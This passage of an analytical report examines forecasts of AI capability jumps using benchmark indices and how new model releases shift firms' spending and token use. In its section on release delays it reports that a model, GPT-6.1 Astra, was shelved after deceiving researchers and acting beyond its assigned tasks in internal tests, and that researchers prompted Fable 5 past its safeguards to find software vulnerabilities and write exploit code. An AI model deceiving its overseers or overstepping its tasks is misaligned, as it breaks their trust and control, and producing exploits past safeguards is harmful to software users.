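Here b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and predicted its final loss accurately. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

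OpenAI could use this method to predict what its training run would produce, but outsiders didn't have the data to do so. The ECI data aren't enough to determine whether GPT-4 was a jump. GPT-4's 7-point lead over GPT-3.5 comes from an earlier version of the index, on which GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 115 to 133.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more on the ECI than Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, but didn't set a record because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored slightly higher in December. Its time horizon, however, impressed the AI Futures forecasters. They had assumed that the horizon would double every 5.5 months, which would have taken it from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to about 400, but METR measured 719. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

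The Opus 4.6 measurement alone would not have justified that conclusion, because its 95% interval started at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), so 400 minutes was well within the range. The forecasters also had other evidence.

How much a customer gained from Claude Fable 5 depended on which models they already used. It beat the previous record, set by GPT-5.5 Pro, by less than a point. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI's first published scores for the two were 161 and 160. But Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. A firm that bought only from Anthropic got about four months of progress at once, while one already using OpenAI's best model gained very little.

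Epoch AI's table doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a score of 159.2 for it on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version also uses Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so the score can't be meaningfully compared with Fable 5's on the public index.

GPT-6 Astra is the only model in the table whose expected score comes from a line fitted entirely to data collected before its release. Epoch AI's line gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports a score of 166, which is slightly above the line. The difference may only reflect a change in the index, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose by about a point between the index's two versions.

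Astra's gains were also uneven. In Artificial Analysis' September tests, it solved 59% of a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it was also far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make up an answer. But it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Whether a forecast of a jump was correct could therefore depend on whether it was about software or office work.

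Two releases missing from the table were further above the trend than any model in it since o1. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7, compared with the 159.4 projected from earlier records, though 159.4 is within the 90% interval for its score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above Epoch AI's September line, or five months of progress at the recent pace. That score is at the top of the line's 90% range, which makes Fable 5.2 the best candidate for a jump since o1. However, the score comes from the new Bayesian method that Barry describes, and the line comes from the old one. Confirming a jump would require redrawing the line with scores from the new method.

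A record score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Testing whether o1 was a jump

OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December, 96 days later. On Epoch AI's September 2026 version of the index, o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The full o1 scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The record therefore rose by 6.0 points. The two trends that Epoch AI estimated, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, imply much smaller gains over 96 days:

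at 6 points a year: 6 × 96 ÷ 365 = 1.6 points

at 14 points a year: 14 × 96 ÷ 365 = 3.7 points

The gain from o1-mini to o1 was nearly four times what the slower trend implied, and measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. The top of o1-mini's interval is still 2.9 points below the bottom of o1's. This is a rough check, because the two scores share benchmarks and their errors may be related. The 2.9-point gap is smaller than the 3.7 points the faster trend implied, so the gain could still fit that trend. The result is strong evidence that progress had left the slower trend, but only weak evidence that o1 was exceptional among reasoning models.

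According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rule of thumb, the rise in the record score over about three months was equivalent to slightly more than one doubling.

Measuring from o1-mini understates the change, because o1-mini was already a reasoning model. The previous record belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, whose score is 130 by definition. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, the record rose by 12.7 points in 180 days. The slower trend would have added 3.0 points in that time, and the faster one 6.9. Even at the bottom of o1's interval, the gain is 10.9 points. The arrival of reasoning models was therefore a jump by either standard, spread over two releases, o1-mini and o1.

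In September 2024, a forecaster would have had a strong hint of a jump but no proof. The o1-mini model scored 4 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, but this was still within the 90% range for the next such model, the top of which was about 137.7. In December the top of the range was 139.2, and o1 scored more than 3 points above it. Detecting the jump at the time was harder than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI drew the line later, using models released up to February 2025.

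The test gives nearly the same result on an older version of the index, where Epoch AI scored o1-mini at 136.4 and o1 at 142.3. Other comparisons change more between versions. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the older one and 0.3 points behind on the newer one.

### Why a finished model may not go on sale

A forecast can be right about a model's capability but wrong about its release date, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray,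 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI's customers had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on sale by 17 November. The delay affected only the top of OpenAI's range, since the company did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Other companies also kept releasing models. The cancellation made a difference of a few weeks at most to a forecast of the best available score, but it could have mattered much more to a forecast of OpenAI's own sales.

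Forecasters can allow for such delays by estimating the chance of success at each step separately. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of finishing a model by the end of the quarter, a finished model has a 75% chance of passing its safety tests in time, and a model that passes has a 95% chance of avoiding government restrictions. The chance that customers can buy it by the end of the quarter is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95, or 57%, compared with the 80% that a forecaster would give by considering only whether the company could build the model.

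These hurdles depend partly on how capable a model is. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might reach the company's "critical" threshold. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for similar reasons. More capable models may therefore be held longer before release, in which case forecasts based on the gaps between past releases would be too early.

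Companies can shorten the delay by accepting cruder safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It still launched with filters it knew were too broad. The filters sent most biology and chemistry requests, and any cybersecurity requests they flagged, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Those customers could buy the newest model but couldn't fully use its new capability.

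Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the exploit. The company has an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, the controls had little to do with any capability that only Fable 5 had. A forecaster following benchmark scores could not have predicted the controls.

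The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers had gone without the model for 19 days, a little longer than the two weeks in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, so the suspension took up most of that period.

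Anthropic's announcement shows that Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, not in March or July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* probably puts the release in July because the model returned that month after the interruption. The mistaken date of 24 July is when Anthropic released a different model, Claude Opus 5.

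## Why a better model may raise, lower or leave unchanged what a firm spends

Once a better model is on sale, each firm has to decide which jobs to give it. Using a model on a job pays off when the success rate times the value of the finished work exceeds the cost of the model plus the cost of checking its output:

gain = success rate × value of the work − model cost − checking cost

Suppose a finished task is worth $20, checking it costs $9 of someone's time, and the model costs $1. A model that succeeds 40% of the time loses the firm money, and one that succeeds 60% of the time makes money:

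at 40%: 0.40 × $20 − $1 − $9 = −$2

at 60%: 0.60 × $20 − $1 − $9 = +$2

The firm breaks even at 50%. It spends nothing on AI for this task below that level and $1 each time above it. Going from 60% to 90% would make the task more profitable but add nothing to the AI bill.

In this example, the cost of checking affects the break-even rate much more than the model's price does. Halving the price lowers the rate only from 50% to 47.5%, while halving the cost of checking lowers it to 27.5%. Lari Hämäläinen of the consultancy McKinsey uses a version of the rule that ignores the model's price, as Estrada (2026) reports in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*. If a job takes a person an hour and checking takes six minutes, an agent that succeeds more than 10% of the time could already be worth using.

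That threshold is so low because the calculation assumes a failed attempt wastes only six minutes. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that mistakes waste more time in its model of a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. A correct answer from the AI model saves the analyst time, but after a wrong one the analyst has to redo the whole task and loses extra time. If a correct answer halves the time an alert takes and a wrong one adds half as much again, the AI model has to be right on more than half of the alerts to save time overall.

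Casoria and colleagues added token prices and the one-off cost of new software, training and procedures, then ran 10,000 simulations of each set-up. Most set-ups lost money. The researchers estimate that the analysts' work costs about $4,800 a day without AI. A firm using the most accurate models could justify a one-off cost equal to about 10% of that daily amount over three years, or roughly $500,000 in total. If those models worked with full autonomy, the limit rose to 80–90%, or more than $4 million. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, so the dollar amounts are rough. The finding that accuracy and autonomy matter more than token prices is probably more reliable.

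### Improvements that firms don't pay for

Suppose a firm uses a model that does the $20 task correctly 95% of the time for $1. A new model succeeds 98% of the time but costs $3. The extra three percentage points are worth 0.03 × $20, or 60 cents, which is less than the extra $2, so the firm keeps the old model. It would switch only if the finished work were worth more than about $67. Use of the marketplace OpenRouter fits this pattern. According to *State of AI* (2026), closed models there tend to get the high-value tasks, while open ones handle large volumes of less valuable work.

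The same three points could be worth much more if they let the firm stop checking, which depends on what an undetected mistake costs. With these figures, the firm does best using the new model unchecked if a mistake costs between about $47 and $380. If mistakes cost less, it can use the old model unchecked, and if they cost more, it should keep the old model and the checks. Firms may also stop checking when they shouldn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as agents' tasks get longer, checking becomes the main constraint, and that pressure to cut costs leads firms to skip it and accept hidden risks.

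A small gain in reliability also matters more on long jobs. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 20-step project rises from about a third to two thirds. An improvement worth 60 cents on a single task could therefore lift a long project's chance of success past a 50% threshold, and the firm would start paying for work it had never given to AI. More broadly, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do, which would make firms' current use a poor guide to what they will buy.

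A better model can also lower the bill by needing fewer tokens. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.5 on a medium setting matched the best score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. Each token cost 67% more. Tunguz calculates that a task costing $1 on Sonnet would cost 40 cents on Opus:

$1 × 1.67 × 0.24 = $0.40

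This assumes that input tokens fell by as much as output tokens. If half the original dollar paid for input tokens and their number stayed the same, the task would cost $1.03 on Opus, and the saving would disappear. Newer models don't always use fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, according to The Decoder.

A firm with many kinds of work may see all these effects at once. The table shows a firm that does 1,000 tasks of each kind a month.

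| Tasks | AI bill before | AI bill after |
|---|---|---|
| The old model failed too often to be worth using | $0 | $1,000 |
| The old model already did them well | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The new model does them with fewer tokens | $1,000 | $400 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,400 |

The bill rises by 20%. If only 500 of the first 1,000 tasks had become worth doing, it would have fallen by 5%.

### Delays, cheaper models and longer tasks

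Spending may not change for months after a model passes a firm's threshold. The firm first has to change how people work, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that this reorganisation can lower productivity before raising it. Even on OpenRouter, where a developer can switch models by changing one line of text, buyers switch gradually. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, expect large firms that have tested their systems with a particular model to switch even more slowly.

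Budgets cause further delay. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 companies for *TokenBudgeting* and found that most set a hard limit on AI use. Uber spent its annual budget for coding agents in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with case-by-case exceptions. An employee who has reached the limit can get better work out of a new model, but the firm won't spend more until someone raises the limit. At many of the companies, most employees came nowhere near their limits, so the limits restrain total spending less than they might seem to. One large US airline instead bases each project's token budget on the revenue it expects from the project, which is closer to the buyer's rule.

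Firms can also save money by sending easy work to cheaper models. A travel technology company that Huang and colleagues interviewed changed its default model from Opus to Sonnet, so employees now have to choose Opus deliberately. This becomes more attractive as the cheaper models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both did better on benchmarks than the models they replaced, at half the price or less. A firm that moved 80% of its output tokens from Sol to Luna would cut the average price it paid from $10 to $2.40 per million.

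Longer tasks push spending up instead. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most were input tokens, because at each step the agent resends a growing record of its past work. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to that record, the model reads 275,000 tokens over 10 steps and 1.05 million over 20. Doubling the number of steps therefore nearly quadruples the input, although caching makes the repeated part much cheaper.

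Using more tokens doesn't always produce better work. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, with a difference of about two million tokens for Kimi-K2. A model that fails less often could therefore reduce what users spend on the work they already give it, but it could also lead them to give it longer jobs.

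### Other reasons spending might rise

If a capability jump raises spending in the way the buyer's rule implies, spending should rise most on work that no earlier model did well enough. The rise should also be concentrated among firms that can use the new model, and should occur even where prices haven't changed. A rise in total AI spending after a launch is much weaker evidence, because launches coincide with many other changes.

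A model's price can change at the same time as its capability. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it also cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds, gave developers a new control over how much work the model does, and updated Claude Code, as The Decoder reported. One early customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* said that Opus models had been too expensive, which suggests the price cut mattered to at least some buyers. It's hard to separate the effect of a lower price from that of a better model, because estimates of the price effect differ so much. On OpenRouter, *State of AI* associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5–0.7% more use, while the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated implies about 12% more. The lower figure comes from comparing different models, and cheap models are often weaker, so it probably understates the effect of cutting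 the price of a given model.

New products can raise spending too. Huang and colleagues estimate that coding accounts for more than 70% of the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. To be useful, coding agents needed both capable models and software that lets a model edit files and run programs. If a company releases a better agent and a better model together, we can't tell from its revenue whether customers were paying for the agent or the model.

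An AI company short of chips has to limit how much customers use, so its sales can rise when it gets more chips, even if the model stays the same. Firms whose budgets start in January may spend more then, regardless of which models came out in December. Launches also bring marketing and press coverage, which can attract new customers even when the model is only slightly better.

The largest problem is the general upward trend in spending. In Zhang and colleagues' data, paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, or roughly 23% a month, so spending would appear to jump after almost any date.

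Revenue can also affect capability. AI companies buy the computing power for their next model with revenue and with money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model, a company releases a new version once it expects a large enough gain in profit. Capability and revenue would therefore rise together even if better models had no effect on spending. Showing that a better model came before a rise in spending doesn't prove that it caused the rise, because a company that correctly expects demand to grow will build a stronger model in advance.

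### Separating cause from coincidence

The simplest study compares use or spending before and after a release. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) says that using this method on OpenRouter assumes that no other event around the same time affected demand by a similar amount, and that the release did not lead people to join or leave OpenRouter. If the release did attract customers from elsewhere, their arrival would look like growth in the whole market.

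The first assumption rarely holds, because rival models come out so often. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released one of similar or greater capability. But it fell by about 21% in the few periods without such a release, so the comparison alone can't show that new rivals caused the decline. To test that, the researchers had to look at which models gained the lost share. Their finding also concerns shares, and a model's revenue can hold steady while its share falls sharply if the market is growing fast enough.

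Another approach, called difference-in-differences, compares tasks that a release affects strongly with tasks it affects less. Suppose spending on coding rises by 40% after a release that mainly improves coding, while spending on translation rises by 25%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an effect of 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any influence that raises both kinds of spending equally, such as a general trend.

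Subtracting the growth in translation spending from the growth in coding spending isolates a release's effect on coding only if the two would have grown at the same rate without the release. That is doubtful. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of programming use halves in about nine weeks, while its share of translation use doesn't decline. This suggests that new models matter less for translation, which makes it a useful comparison, but it also shows that the two markets behave differently. The method also overestimates the effect if a firm pays for extra coding by cutting its translation budget, and underestimates it if the release raised both kinds of spending, because the subtraction removes the shared increase.

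Delayed access gives a better comparison, provided the delay is unrelated to demand. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this delay to estimate the tool's effect, assuming that people in all four countries used other AI tools to a similar extent. The software maintainers who received Claude Mythos Preview early would make a much worse comparison group, because their spending might have grown differently even without early access.

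Interrupted access goes further, because the same people lose a model and then regain it. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was an early example. *Beyond Code* (2025) follows software developers for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Such studies assume that the ban stopped people using ChatGPT, but *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that some developers may have got round the ban and others may never have used ChatGPT. The ban also tests the effect of losing a chatbot altogether, whereas a capability jump replaces one model with a better one.

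The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is much closer to the right test, because customers could still use the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Claude Code can label each pull request, a proposed change to a software project, with the model that helped write it. Among the developers who had used Fable 5, 82% of pull requests had its label before the suspension, 1% during it and 27% after the model returned.

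The developers' output hardly changed. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to +4.3 points. Hua suggests that the older model could already do the work developers gave it, since more than 90% of their pull requests had been merged before Fable 5 came out. This resembles the $20 task with a 95% success rate, where a better model can add little.

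A merge is a crude measure, though. In a sample of these pull requests, 95% of merges were by the developer who wrote the change, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. It doesn't show how long the work took, and Hua cites another study in which each year of progress in models cut the time people needed for assigned tasks by about 8%. The design also assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved together without the suspension. Hua checked this by comparing the suspension with the weeks before the launch, when neither group had Fable 5. The gap between the groups differed by 2.6 points between the two periods. That difference could be chance, but it's larger than the estimated effect of the model.

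Hua measured work, which doesn't directly show what firms spent. Researchers could use the same design to measure spending if they had the firms' bills. But many subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost before the suspension and had to buy credits soon after it, so a higher bill in July could reflect the new terms. Those terms may also partly explain the fall from 82% to 27% of pull requests. Bills from customers who paid by the token throughout would be better evidence.

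Even those bills would show only how firms react within 19 days, which is too short for most to redesign their work or change a budget. Studying a year would capture those slower reactions, but prices, products and rival models also change in that time.

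## How use changes after a model release

Few firms publish what they spend on AI, but OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. Researchers can use this data to study whether a new model draws use away from older ones or adds to total use, though it is hard to show that a model has added to the total when the market is already growing quickly.

### Three releases in early 2025

Fradkin's study used daily data from 11 January to 11 April 2025, which covered 249 models after cleaning. It looked closely at three releases: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

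Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues, whose later paper supersedes Fradkin's, found that use of the old model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter early in 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. New closed models often launch at about the same price as the ones they replace, so a customer who switches and uses the same number of tokens often gets a better model for about the same money.

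Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. No popular model clearly lost use when it was released, and total use grew in step with use of Flash, which looks like market expansion. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, didn't cause a sudden drop in use of other models either. However, use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share.

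### Steady use can hide substitution

Total use of OpenRouter rose about fivefold over the 90 days of Fradkin's data, which at a steady rate is 43% every 20 days. Suppose an older model handles 10 billion tokens a day when a rival is released, and its use would otherwise have grown with the market. Twenty days later, it would be handling 14.3 billion. If it is still at 10 billion, a chart of its use shows no decline, but 4.3 billion tokens a day may have gone to the new model instead. The levelling-off of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be substitution of this kind.

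Short windows also miss customers who switch slowly. Demirer and colleagues plotted the 20 days on either side of each release, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the eventual change in an older model's share happens within three weeks, and two thirds within about two months. Twenty days is long enough to see Anthropic's customers move from one Sonnet model to the next, but probably too short to see most of the effect of a rival's release.

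Free trials before a launch also make it harder to measure how use changes at release. Google offered a free, rate-limited version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about ten days before the full launch, so some customers had already tried it by the launch date. The rate limit restricted how much they could use it, and so how much it could replace their use of other models. Some of them may also have given it work they would never have paid for. Companies sometimes test models under false names too. "Optimus Alpha", which was free on OpenRouter for a while, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

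A single large app can also distort the data. Total use jumps if the app happens to move its traffic to OpenRouter in the week of a release, and a change in its default model can shift billions of tokens from one model to another without any user choosing to switch.

### Later releases

Demirer and colleagues examined more releases, with similarly mixed results. Claude 4 Sonnet drew use away from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as 3.7 had from 3.5, although many customers kept using the older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another fast and cheap model, had little visible effect on use of other models. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using each of the two most popular models was roughly flat until GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, then fell steeply. Almost all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so this was again mostly one company's new model replacing its old ones.

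xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model released in late August 2025, was the only major release in the study after which total tokens on OpenRouter rose well above their earlier path. It won a very large share of tokens within a week, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet and the other leading models continued on trend. But xAI had subsidised it heavily, and it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app. *State of AI* leaves xAI out of its comparison of programming requests because so much use of xAI's models had been free. The release may therefore have added little to spending at first.

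After the other releases, total use kept growing at about its usual pace. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that any one model had a small effect compared with the general trend. That seems right for single releases, but it doesn't rule out a large combined effect. Zhang and colleagues followed four leading models and found that each faced a rival of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks. Frequent releases of better models could sustain the trend even if no single release changed it.

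### Who gains the share an older model loses

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Fradkin presented this research, concludes that new models rarely take demand from other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their data to October 2026, a typical frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the share it loses.

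Much of the disagreement disappears when shares and amounts are considered separately. Zhang and colleagues followed 28 frontier models that were still on sale a year after launch. Their share of tokens fell by 91% between the fourth week and the fifty-second, but the median model's revenue fell by only 8% because the market had grown about twelvefold. Rivals captured nearly all of that growth. A 20-day chart of token counts would show very little of these changes.

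The four-fifths figure depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the new models. The researchers treated models at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, as having constant appeal. When those models lost share, the cause had to be better alternatives, and the researchers credited the loss to whichever models had gained. Setting the minimum age anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks puts the rivals' part between 76% and 90%, but at 52 weeks it drops to 53%. Allowing a company's own models to be closer substitutes for one another raises the part taken by its newer models from about a tenth to a third, and the rivals' part stays near four fifths. (The two can add up to more than 100% because the older model's own appeal may rise and offset some of the loss.)

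Growth in new apps doesn't explain the decline either. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications and found that older models lost share inside them almost as fast as on OpenRouter as a whole. The apps that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest. Older models probably lose share inside apps even faster than these data show, because OpenRouter lists only each app's ten most-used models, and declining models drop off the list.

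Open and closed models compete less with each other than with models of their own kind. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) grouped models by company and tier and studied their use over the 27 weeks to February 2026. When the price of one group rose by 10%, use of another group of the same kind rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a group of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. These figures measure responses to price, not to releases. Lisk also had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter, although changing that assumption barely affected the contrast.

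DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the leading US laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter later rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Use of open models grew faster, so their share increased. Use of closed models might have grown even more without that competition.

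A company's new model quickly replaces its old one, while a rival's new model mostly takes growth that older models might otherwise have had. Nobody has yet shown how much of that growth would have happened without the new models, so the split between substitution and market expansion is still unknown.

### How long users stay

New models spread quickly, but some users stay with old ones. Fradkin found that use of a new model rises fast and settles within weeks. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within apps, where a new frontier model's share typically peaks after about four weeks, sooner in coding apps and later in role-play apps.

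*State of AI* groups users by the month in which they started using a model and counts how many are active in later months. Most groups shrink fast, but about 40% of the May 2025 group for Claude 4 Sonnet and of the June group for Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in month five. The study's most extreme case is GPT-4o Mini, where the users who started in the launch month, July 2024, stayed and every later group left quickly. The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect: users who need a valuable job done build their software around the first model that does it well enough, and then have little reason to leave. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash users stayed, even though its launch had looked like market expansion.

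These lasting groups may have kept using a model for reasons other than its capabilities. For example, people who adopt a model in its first weeks may be more committed users than those who arrive later. The researchers identified the groups after seeing the results. Three of the five researchers work at OpenRouter, which has a commercial interest in how people see the market for models, and the other two work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

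The study's retention rate also doesn't measure how much people use a model. It counts anyone who comes back in a given month, even after a gap, so a developer who moves 95% of their work to a newer model still counts as retained. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, and the study attributes this to their trying the alternatives and finding DeepSeek a better fit.

Using several models makes it easier to keep an old one while trying a new one. Fradkin found that this practice was common among apps on OpenRouter. It was less common among firms on Azure. Demirer and colleagues report that about half of these firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. These firms were probably testing alternatives more than dividing work between models. MIT FutureTech was surprised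 that older models keep users even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, and suggests that testing a new model may take more resources than it appears to.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the market for inference, which means running trained models for users. About half of OpenRouter's classified tokens go to programming. It doesn't cover large firms that negotiate contracts directly with AI companies, or those companies' own products, such as ChatGPT.

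These gaps can make switching look slower or faster than it is. An AI company can move all its chatbot users to a new model overnight by changing the default, while large firms probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

The bias is easier to predict for market expansion. OpenRouter's data probably make releases look more like market expansion, and less like substitution, than they are in the wider market. Zhang and colleagues found that paid revenue on OpenRouter grew roughly 10- to 30-fold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue grew about threefold and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold. Some of OpenRouter's growth must have come from it gaining market share, including customers who previously bought elsewhere. Measured against the AI companies' slower growth, the typical frontier model's revenue would fall by 67–78% in its first year instead of 8%.

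### More tokens, but cheaper ones

Fradkin's totals show how differently use and spending can grow. From January to April 2025, use rose from 50 billion to 250 billion tokens a day, while estimated revenue rose only about 2.4 times, from $85,000 to $200,000 a day:

January: $85,000 ÷ 50,000 million tokens = $1.70 per million

April: $200,000 ÷ 250,000 million tokens = $0.80 per million

Revenue per token fell by more than half. Fradkin calculated revenue at April's prices throughout, so price cuts can't explain the fall. Customers had shifted towards cheaper models, and perhaps also towards input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. The extra 200 billion tokens a day brought in $115,000 a day, or about 58 cents per million tokens, a third of the January average.

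The shift didn't continue at that pace. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token was fairly stable over 2025 as a whole, and Zhang and colleagues estimate a fall of 17% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Still, anyone who used token counts to estimate spending growth in early 2025 would have got more than twice the true figure.

Most use also still goes to models well behind the frontier. Tunguz studied the top models named in OpenRouter's weekly rankings over 30 weeks from November 2025. About 84% of their tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below that week's best named model. The share going to models near the frontier fell slightly, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen, even though the best models improved quickly.

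The 84% is probably too high for the market as a whole. As Tunguz notes, the figures exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A firm that wants only the newest Claude has little reason to use OpenRouter, which charges a fee of about 5%. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a model as near the frontier. In one week in August 2026, the most-used models were on average about 10% behind the best on OpenRouter's list, weighted by tokens. That is right at Tunguz's cut-off, so a slightly looser one could count much more use as near the frontier.

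Even if the 84% were exact, frontier models could still account for most spending. If the 16% of tokens near the frontier each cost ten times as much as the others, they would make up about two thirds of all spending. If a new release raised their share to 20%, with no change in total use, spending would rise by 15%. A release can therefore raise spending even when total use stays the same. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, added a great many tokens that customers didn't pay for.

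## What businesses pay for the most capable models

Claude Fable 5 is the best test so far of how much firms will pay for extra capability. It had the highest ECI score when it went on sale. Its list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released a few weeks later. Fable 5 returned from its suspension on 1 July 2026, so July was its first full month on the market.

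### Fable 5's first month

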